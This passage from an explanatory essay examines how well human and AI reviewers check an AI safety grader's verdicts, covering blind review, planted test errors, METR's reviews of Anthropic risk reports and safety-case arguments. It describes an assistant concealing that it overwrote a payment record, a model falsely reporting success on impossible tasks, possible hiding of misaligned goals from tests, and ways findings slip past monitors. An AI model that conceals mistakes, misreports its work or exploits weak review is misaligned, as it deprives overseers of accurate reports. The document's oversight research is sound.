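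A link also cannot show the reviewer what a model failed to disclose. To confirm that the model hid nothing, the reviewer has to know what it should have disclosed. The grader could list every change the model made in a table, with the message that made the change and the message that disclosed it. An undisclosed change would then have a blank entry in the disclosure column. The grader can still leave a change out, but ordinary software could compile the list from the record of file operations.

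Disagreeing should also be easy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through than participants who only had to click "incorrect". Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a safety team usually cares more about the errors it misses. Many review forms make rejecting harder than approving, because "approve" takes one click while "reject" opens a comment box. Asking for a message number in both cases would make the effort more equal.

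### Does a second person restore independence?

In a *blind double review*, two people score the same transcript without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's, and a third settles their disagreements. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI safety findings, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on evidence against non-blind review. In Skitka's flight experiments, pairs who worked side by side made no fewer errors than people working alone. A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's signed score is in a similar position.

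Suppose each reviewer, working blind, recognises 60% of wrong clearances. If two reviewers' misses are independent, at least one of them will recognise 84%. If they tend to miss the same errors because they had the same training, that figure could fall as low as 60%. If each also wrongly objects to 10% of correct clearances, up to 20% of correct clearances will need a third opinion.

Even when two reviewers are fully independent, double review is a poor way to search a large pile of clearances. In the worked example, ten of 9,613 clearances were wrong. Two people who both read the same random 200 have about a 16% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they read 400 different clearances between them, the chance is about 22% for the same number of hours. A second reviewer is more useful when a particular transcript matters, for instance because a safety report relies on it or because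 the first reviewer disagreed with the grader.

### Does a second AI?

A second AI reviewer costs far less than a second human reviewer and does not tire. Developers can also hide the first verdict from it completely, which is hard to do with colleagues who share an office. If they show it the first verdict, it may do little more than repeat it.

*Grounded but Not Immune* tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files by adding one false sentence, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. That sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge similarly investigated and stated the right conclusion, then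 deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier reviews helped preserve correct verdicts but also reduced corrections of wrong ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but such a note also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

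*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) isolated the effect of an earlier conclusion more precisely. Six AI agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report, and an AI auditor had to identify the step where a defect had entered. Some reports included a line naming the suspected step, and Arslan deleted only that line. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step, for chains run by two models.

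| Agents' suggestions | Chain model | Line included | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not include the right step | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Did not include the right step | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Included the right step | GPT-4.1 Mini | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Included the right step | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the auditor saw the GPT agents' wrong suggestions, it did worse than random guessing among the five possible steps. It was capable of the task, since it found the right step 60.3% of the time when given the raw documents instead of the reports. Stronger auditors also relied on the suggestion line. On the same kind of case, deleting that line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

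Arslan describes the auditors as relaying the agents' reports more than checking them, partly because they made no accusation in any of the 7,996 defect-free cases where every agent had stayed silent. Making no accusation was correct in those cases, so this is weak evidence of relaying. The auditors' responses to false alarms are better evidence. When an agent wrongly reported a defect, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of cases for one chain model and 63% for the other.

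By the table's figures, deleting the conclusion helps overall only when more than about a quarter of conclusions are wrong. A safety grader that errs on 3% of transcripts is far below that, so hiding its verdict could make the second AI less accurate overall. The threshold depends on the task, since deletion caused no measurable loss in Arslan's second simulation, of software delivery. Whatever the threshold, a team that wants the second AI to expose the first one's mistakes should give more weight to the top two rows, and send disagreements to a person instead of letting the second verdict replace the first.

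It also matters whether the earlier claim is reassuring or alarming. Liu and Gao gave AI code auditors false notes about security flaws. False assurances that a safety check existed cut one DeepSeek model's detection rate for flawed functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the study's eleven model set-ups. They improved this model's accuracy because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Yet when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%), so it could have checked the assurances but mostly hadn't.

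That resembles the worry about human reviewers and clearances. However, *Grounded but Not Immune* found the reverse on four of its five sets of tasks, where false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. One possible reason is that an auditor knows where to check an alarm about a particular line of code, but has nothing specific to refute in an expert's general verdict of failure.

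Liu and Gao found that changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new ones the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Printing the relevant source line beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Having the model audit the code before seeing the notes, as in judge-first review, did little against false assurances. A separate step that checked every claim and showed the auditor which ones the code contradicted raised detection from 54% to 66% on new functions. For a second model, the improvement was half as large and not statistically significant.

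These experiments suggest giving a second AI reviewer the transcript and the criteria, without the first grader's score or the auditing agent's summary. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, but this isn't guaranteed. Two AI reviewers that both learned to treat a polite apology as a sign of honesty will wrongly clear the same transcript, even if neither defers to the other.

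### Is blinding worth the time?

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) tried hiding a model's labels from annotators, then gave it up. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, DeepSeek-V3 labeled Polish texts for 24 emotions and similar qualities, and two annotators checked its labels on 40 texts. The annotators agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the model's labels and asked for independent ones, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

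The decision saved time, but it relied on agreement as a measure of quality. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 labels wrong. An annotator who sees its labels rejects 2 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones, and so agrees with the model on 80. Without seeing the labels, the same annotator rejects 6 of the wrong ones and the same 18 right ones, and agrees on 76. Agreement falls by four points, while the share of wrong labels rejected triples from 20% to 60%. But the same four-point fall could also mean that the annotator caught no more errors and rejected four more correct labels, and nobody can tell which happened without known right answers.

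The comparison was also small, and the annotators had no definitions of the labels. If they relabelled the same 40 texts, as the description suggests, they may have remembered some of the model's answers. In the project's final figures, each annotator agreed with the model slightly more (0.82 and 0.80 on a scale up to 1) than with the other annotator (0.79). We would expect this if both had relied on the model's suggestions, but the model's labels, which combined three runs, may also have been more consistent than a person's.

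Blinding does not always add 50% to review time. In Schroeder and colleagues' tagging experiment, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though the extra time may have come from an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. By contrast, *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions made nearly all of its expert annotators faster and caused negligible bias. Those suggestions came from models of mediocre accuracy and may have been easier to resist than a fluent modern grader's.

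Errors caught per hour is a fairer measure. If blind review takes 50% longer, it has to catch 1.5 times as many errors per transcript to match the hourly rate of assisted review. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people without AI help corrected nearly 1.8 times as many of the AI's errors as those who saw Claude's list of answers. At that ratio, blind reviewers would catch about 19% more errors per hour. The 50% and 1.8 figures come from different tasks, so a safety team would have to measure both for itself.

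### One wrong clearance, reviewed twice

In the payment-record scenario, the assistant overwrote a supplier's record in message 8, restored an old copy in message 11, and told the user in message 12 that the record was restored and everything was up to date. The grader gave the transcript a 2 for concealment.

In a verdict-first review, the score of 2 is at the top of the screen, followed by the reason: the assistant promptly told the user about the problem and fixed it. The reviewer clicks a link to message 12 and finds that the assistant did mention restoring the record, so the citation is accurate. They skim a few more messages and see nothing alarming. Accepting the score takes one click, while changing it requires a comment. The reviewer signs after four minutes. A colleague who opens the file later sees the score and the signature, and signs too.

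In a judge-first review, the screen shows the transcript and two facts the team decided in advance that the user must learn: the assistant overwrote the record, and the current version is an older copy. The form has a box for each fact, where the reviewer enters the message that discloses it. The reviewer finds the overwriting in message 8, sees from the file's date that the copy is three weeks old, and looks for where the assistant admits either fact. The assistant admits neither in message 12, so the reviewer leaves both boxes empty and enters a 7, which the software locks.

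The reviewer then sees the grader's score of 2, wonders whether "restored" was enough of a hint, and changes their own score from 7 to 4, much as many of Agudo's participants moved to "medium". But the original 7 is still on file, and because it is five points from the grader's score, the transcript goes to a colleague, who receives the same list but neither score. The first reading alone has taken 15 minutes.

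It could still have gone wrong if the reviewer had missed the date on the copy and taken "restored" as an admission. They would have entered a 3, and the two scores would have been close enough that no colleague would have seen the transcript. The clearance would then have gone through after nearly four times as much work.

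## How can a review team keep its judgement over months?

A team could introduce judge-first review in January, and by June its reviewers could be entering a score of 2 without reading what they are scoring. Their agreement with the grader would look much the same in both months. To check whether reviewers still catch errors, the team needs to regularly give them cases with errors it already knows about.

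### Planting known errors

Airports have used planted errors for years. An X-ray machine with *threat image projection* occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't raise an alarm in time, the machine displays a message that they missed a planted threat.

In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger studied when results on planted threats are good enough to judge an individual screener. They recommended pooling many results and using a large, representative library of threats, because an object's angle and the clutter around it make some threats much harder to see. It is harder to find out whether planted threats also help screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. A 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues suggests they might. Short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback after each answer helped people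 keep catching targets when these became rare again.

A safety team could seed a wrong clearance by attaching a score of 2 and a plausible reason to a transcript with a known violation. For a wrong flag, it could attach an 8 and some citations to a clean transcript. It should also track how reviewers treat findings known to be correct, or a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score. The software must remove every seed before anyone counts violations, or the safety report will include fake ones.

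The number of seeds a team needs depends on how precisely it wants to measure the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch a share p of n seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a catch rate near 50%, about 96 seeds give a margin of ten percentage points.

Detecting a decline takes more, because both the earlier and the later rate are uncertain. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p̄ is the average of the two rates, the number of seeds it needs in each period is

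n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

A fall from 60% to 40% takes about 97 seeds per quarter, and a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 387.

Few reviewers read enough transcripts to be measured individually. The reviewer in the office-assistant audit opens eight transcripts a week, or 104 a quarter, so 97 seeds would leave only seven real ones. To keep seeds to 5% of the work, a reviewer would have to read 1,940 transcripts a quarter, which takes about 25 hours a week at ten minutes each.

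Five reviewers could share the 97 seeds, but each person's catch rate would then have a margin of error of about 22 points. One person's decline can also be hard to see in the team's average. If one reviewer falls from 60% to 20% while the other four stay at 60%, the average falls only to 52%, and the team has about a one-in-five chance of detecting that drop.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers catch real ones. In the detection model used earlier for rare violations, with d = 2, raising the share of wrong clearances from 0.1% to 5% lowers the best threshold from about 4.5 to 2.5. Misses fall from 99% to 68%, while needless objections rise to about 0.7% of clean transcripts. These figures come from the model rather than from real reviewers, and the benefit may disappear if the team stops seeding.

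It also disappears if reviewers learn to spot the seeds. They might notice that an edited message has the wrong timestamp, or remember a scenario from the spring. Suppose their catch rate for real errors has fallen from 60% to 40%, but they now recognise a third of the seeds as seeds. They catch all of those and 40% of the rest, so the measured rate is still 60%.

The most convincing planted errors are probably real grader mistakes that the team found by other means and has not shown to these reviewers. The team could also include transcripts with harmless edits. If reviewers object to those as well, they are reacting to the editing. Immediate feedback, like that given to airport screeners, would teach reviewers what they missed, but also how to recognise planted errors.

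Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Their position paper does not test any of these responses. Anthropic's planted commands in Claude Code show that seeding can measure how well people check an AI agent's actions, but each tester was shown only one planted command and so had little chance to learn the pattern.

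### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Airport data also support limiting volume. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found in four months of planted-threat results that screeners caught fewer threats on longer shifts when many bags were coming through. On these busy shifts, the decline began within the first ten minutes. European rules normally limit screeners to about 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. That limit can't be applied directly to safety review, because a bag takes seconds to check and a transcript takes minutes. But long sessions and high volume also occur together in safety review, and Claude Code's testers showed a similar decline within a session.

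A team could set its own limit by comparing results on seeds from the start and end of each session. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 97 seeds in each group, so a small team would need to collect results for several months.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Nobody appears to have tested this on people who review AI findings. Moving reviewers to a new project every month could do harm, because they would never learn how a particular model usually reports its work. Alternating between assisted and unassisted review on the same project avoids that problem.

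Blind review also keeps up the skill of reading transcripts. Their proposal for regular unaided practice has the same purpose. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

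That result is worrying for safety reviewers, whose work is entirely mental. The study did not test whether regular practice prevents the loss, and with only 16 pilots it can only suggest how mental skills fade. Even if practice does not prevent the loss, unaided review is useful because each blind score is an independent label that the team can use to validate the grader. A reviewer who scores two transcripts a week this way produces about 100 labels a year.

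### Training on real errors

Letting people experience an AI's mistakes may help more than telling them that it makes mistakes, which does little. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they still did not check everything they should have.

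In 2007, Schwaninger and colleagues reported that computer-based training with X-ray images improved airport screeners' detection of planted threats at work, including types they had not practised on. Safety reviewers could similarly train on a library of the grader's real errors, each with the full transcript and a note on the message that contradicts the verdict. The team would have to keep these errors separate from its unused seeds.

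Showing reviewers their own results may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers two rounds of three short Python tasks, with an AI agent writing the code. In one task per round, the agent made a mistake that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 such mistakes (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

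The programmers checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising what they found. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. However, everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice, and it might not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when a task with an obvious failure came immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers may need reminding more than once a year that the grader can be wrong.

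### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Pilots who felt accountable also double-checked more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability directly, using simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Participants who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In Skitka's other training experiment, an instruction to verify every directive had not reduced the bias. People who expect to have to justify themselves may have a reason to look at evidence they would otherwise skip.

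The experiment was short, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through a year of routine sign-offs. How reviewers are held accountable probably matters too. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they must explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has not revealed what answer they want. Otherwise people tend to give the answer they think the audience prefers. So a reviewer who must justify every objection to a manager waiting to release the model is accountable in a way that encourages approval.

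Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. For most sign-offs nobody does, so the team has to rely on seeds and later blind rereads. If the team punishes every missed seed, reviewers can protect themselves by objecting to anything slightly odd. A short meeting in which the reviewer explains how they reached a verdict, for both seeded and ordinary transcripts, would be closer to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe.

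### Warning signs in the records

Seeds arrive slowly, but review software records something every day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for three changes:

- Reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or do not get longer when the work becomes more complex.
- Reviewers overrule the AI less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

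They propose the last of these themselves and base the others on earlier research. A safety team could also track the number of comments per review, which fell among experienced reviewers of AI-written code.

Improvement in the AI could also explain such changes, as with the reviews of AI-written code, but seeds can help show which explanation is right. If overrides of real findings fall while the catch rate on seeds stays level, the grader has probably improved, but if both fall, the reviewers have probably got worse.

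The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that a record of activity can mislead. In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40 cases they examined something that mattered for the task. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant, so they recognised the defect in only 30. A manager who counted checks would have rated nearly everyone as careful, yet participants left 43 of the 71 defects unfixed.

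Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures either. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they did not, perhaps because they spent more time reading and thinking when they succeeded. A manager who measured effort by keystrokes would have wrongly concluded that they worked less hard in those cases.

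Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But fixing a defect takes time, so some of the difference must be a result of finding it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, though mainly when compared with their usual ratings. They were more likely to have caught the defect when they felt more thorough than usual, but those who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others.

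The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Dissanayake and colleagues found no single behaviour that reliably marks good or bad oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues mostly propose tracking changes over time rather than judging a single review by its length. A team should compare reviewers with their own past records and treat a change as a reason to look closer. If someone's typical review drops from 15 minutes to six, a colleague could do a blind reread of some of their sign-offs, or the team could send them more seeds.

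Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risks that managers may use data from such monitoring to evaluate staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the team expects ten minutes per transcript can leave one open for that long without reading it.

### Reviewers who gain nothing from approval

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody check an AI output if they benefit from its approval, and that organisations drop targets that reward reviewing quickly. They do not test either idea. In the office-assistant case, the researcher who wrote the scenarios and needs the audit finished by Friday should not sign it off. Another team can sign it off, but its members still work for a company that wants to release the model.

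METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what an outside organisation can add. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. From February 11, a small METR team had access to the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of the team's questions in a chat channel. The company could redact METR's review or veto its publication.

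METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but not with all of Anthropic's reasoning. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because the model could have recognised artificial scenarios and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was also uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. It said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

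METR also objected to how Anthropic used its survey of 16 employees. Two had originally answered that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three that it likely could within three months. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it was very unsure how much. The follow-up may also have cleared up real misunderstandings. Questioning all 16 again would have avoided singling out the employees whose answers were less convenient.

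By asking questions, METR found gaps that readers of the report could not have seen. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. The 12 unscored conversations in the office-assistant audit were the same kind of gap. Anthropic had people check that the unscanned environments did not look worse than the rest, and METR downgraded its concern. After Anthropic revised its report in March, METR removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

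METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR again had some non-public material for its review. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found Anthropic's support for its conclusion inadequate.

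METR's access varied a good deal after that. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Outsiders who work only from a report can find weak arguments in it, but they cannot find a violation that an AI grader cleared and the report omits.

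METR also had extensive internal data for the section on automated research in the same August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic stated in the public report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but conceded in the private version that it plausibly had. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97.

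METR's greater access did not let the public check more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as readers of a system card have to trust the company that published it, although METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion.

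Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and specified that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of its chief executive's promise of employee-level access. Access alone won't settle every dispute, because outside reviewers often have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

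Outside reviewers can also suffer from automation bias if they read the grader's scores first. Their independence from the company protects them against pressure to approve, but not against a persuasive summary. They would need a random sample of raw transcripts, without scores, to check the findings for themselves.

An outside team could also test the company's own reviewers. In its review of the sabotage report, METR recommended red-teaming Anthropic's review processes, such as the monitoring of Claude Code and the review of code changes, by deliberately trying to get problems past them. For safety findings, the outside team could write false findings to plant among the real ones and keep the list, so that nobody at the company would know which were false until the reviewers had signed.

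## How much weight can a safety argument put on a human sign-off?

Once a reviewer has signed a finding, a developer can cite it as a reason to release a model. Developers can set out such reasons in a *safety case*. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* uses the term for a report that argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace this engineering method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

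A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that the office assistant will not cause serious harm while in use, and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. One narrower claim could be that the model does not hide its mistakes from users, and the signed audit could be the evidence for it. But the AI grader had supplied most of that evidence before anyone signed, so it is unclear how much the signature adds.

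### When an argument rests on an AI's judgement

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer might use into four kinds. An inability argument claims that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument claims that it could not do so given safeguards such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe, but claims that it won't because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument claims that the system is safe because credible AI advisors have assessed it and judged it to be safe.

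Deference to AI advisors requires that they be able to judge safety at least as reliably as the people who would otherwise decide, and that they be trustworthy enough to give judgements of that quality consistently. If both premises hold, evaluators can use the advisors' claims much as regulators use the opinions of human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on deference last, once AI systems are too complex for people to assess.

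However, an audit with an AI grader already involves a small amount of deference. A trustworthiness argument requires a reliable evaluation of the model's behaviour in many circumstances, and the grader did nearly all of that evaluation in the office-assistant audit. It judged single transcripts rather than the safety of a whole system, but a safety case that uses its verdicts still needs both premises.

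A human sign-off can hide how much a safety case relies on an AI grader. Suppose the case states that the grader found concealment in under 2% of conversations. An assessor would ask how often the grader is wrong. If the case instead states that the safety team reviewed the audit and confirmed the result, the assessor might ask about the team's qualifications, which are probably good. But if the reviewer opened eight transcripts and accepted the grader's scores, the evidence is nearly the same in both versions. The second version is still mostly a deference argument, even though nobody has had to show that the grader is accurate.

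### Testing the premises

For the signature to count as evidence in its own right, the developer needs an argument like this:

1. The AI grader is usually right.
2. When it is wrong, the reviewer would notice.
3. The reviewer's errors differ enough from the grader's.
4. Therefore, the sign-off lowers the risk of relying on a wrong finding.

The evidence for the first premise should be the grader's error rates on findings of the same kind, measured separately for flags and clearances against labels from people who had not seen the grader's verdicts. Those rates may not hold for a new model or a harder task. Clymer and colleagues note that deference is most useful where developers can't evaluate the work themselves, such as judging whether thousands of pages of research show that a system is safe. But in those cases developers also have no reliable labels for testing the AI advisor. One proposed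 solution is to use trusted weaker systems to develop stronger ones in small steps, so that no advisor has to judge work far beyond the tasks it was tested on. Clymer and colleagues rate this as moderately practical because it would probably need advances in understanding how models work internally.

Even a grader that is right about all 400 conversations may not be enough, because the team could still be wrong about what they show. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that developers cannot safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead, they run substitute tests, such as honesty evaluations, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model.

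A safety argument that relies on human sign-off needs to state how often reviewers correct the AI's mistakes, with a separate rate for cases where the AI wrongly reported no problem. The most direct way to measure these rates is to plant known errors among the findings and count how many the reviewers correct. Reviewers' seniority is not enough evidence that they will catch errors. In a mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

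There are reasons to expect a low correction rate for the hardest findings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that "human approval does not indicate correctness" for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems can make mistakes that no colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce work faster than people can read it carefully, and may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow.

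This is an argument, not an experiment, and its examples of AI errors are ones that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Many safety findings are also easy to judge once someone reads the right messages. Anyone who compares messages 8 and 12 of the payment-record transcript can see that the assistant overwrote the record and never admitted it. Human approval of such a finding can be good evidence if the person read the transcript.

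### What a signature is worth

If verdicts are simply yes or no, and signing means agreeing with the grader, the effect of a signature follows from two measures introduced earlier:

odds that the finding is right after sign-off = odds before × keep rate / (1 − correction rate)

The fraction compares the share of correct findings that the reviewer signs with the share of wrong findings they sign. Someone who signs everything has a keep rate of 1 and a correction rate of 0, so the fraction is 1 and their signature doesn't change the odds that a finding is correct.

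In the invented comparison of two groups of reviewers, the grader was right on 900 of 1,000 findings, so the odds that a finding was correct were 9 to 1 before review. The group that could not see the grader's verdicts kept 90% of the correct findings and corrected 60% of the wrong ones, so its agreement multiplied those odds by 2.25. The group that saw the verdicts kept 98% and corrected 20%, so its agreement multiplied the odds by only about 1.2. About 4.7% of the findings that the first group agreed with were wrong, compared with 8.3% for the second group and 10% with no review. The second group was more accurate overall, but its sign-off was weaker evidence that a finding was correct.

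The correction rate must be measured on the grader's own errors, or on seeded errors that are just as hard to spot. A rate measured this way already reflects any overlap between the reviewer's errors and the grader's, so the third premise adds nothing. It matters when the developer estimates the reviewer's skill in some other way, such as from training cases.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands planted in Claude Code shows how misleading such an estimate can be. People caught 13.6% of all the planted commands, but only six of the 116 (about 5%) that the automated classifier missed. Based on the first figure, a person's approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by at most 1.16. For commands that had already passed the classifier, the limit was about 1.05. The commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

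Training could increase the overlap between the errors AI graders make and the errors human reviewers miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch. If a general-purpose model trained on human ratings is used as a grader, its wrong clearances could therefore look especially reasonable to human reviewers. How strong this effect is in current graders is unclear, but a developer could look for it by comparing how often reviewers correct real errors with how often they correct artificial ones.

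Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on someone acting when a reviewer objects, which could be checked against a record of past objections and their outcomes. The prospect of human review must also not make people careless earlier on. For example, a team might accept a weaker grader because a person will check its work. Review may even increase the risk if reviewers can dismiss correct flags, so it also matters how often they keep them.

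A developer that has measured none of this should assume that the human sign-off does not reduce the risk (a factor of one) and argue directly that the AI grader is reliable. It might still have a good case for release, but it would have to state that the case rests on an AI's judgement.

### Adding up signed findings

A safety case usually combines many findings, which may share the same flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical AI agent that has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Treated as independent evidence, the papers would make the risk look very low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong together. The overall assessment would then be far too confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

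Signatures do little to prevent errors that come from a shared assumption. A reviewer can check each of ten papers against its own data and sign them all without testing the assumption they share. The reviewers may share it too, since the paper lists shared biases among human reviewers as a source of correlated error, along with the AI systems' shared training and the researchers' shared methods. In the office-assistant audit, every signed finding assumed that the model behaves in a simulated office as it would in a real one.

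Clymer and colleagues' rules for combining probabilities allow for links between claims. The chance that claims A and B are both true is P(A given B) × P(B), not P(A) × P(B). But someone has to estimate P(A given B), and the signed findings alone don't provide it. The links can also change. If a new model learns a form of deception that all the earlier tests had ruled out, findings that seemed unrelated could become wrong at the same time.

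An AI agent could simplify the task by picking out a few key findings for people to combine, but the UK researchers point out that the problem then becomes whether to trust the agent's choice, rather than how to combine the evidence. The auditing agent's packet of 25 transcripts had the same weakness. A safety case could instead list the assumptions that several findings share, with someone assigned to try to disprove each one. That is probably a better use of an expert's week than giving a few hundred more sign-offs.

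### Would the argument be stronger without the reviewer?

If a human sign-off adds little, a developer might do better to leave the decision to the AI wherever the AI is the better judge. The best evidence for this view is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

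| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

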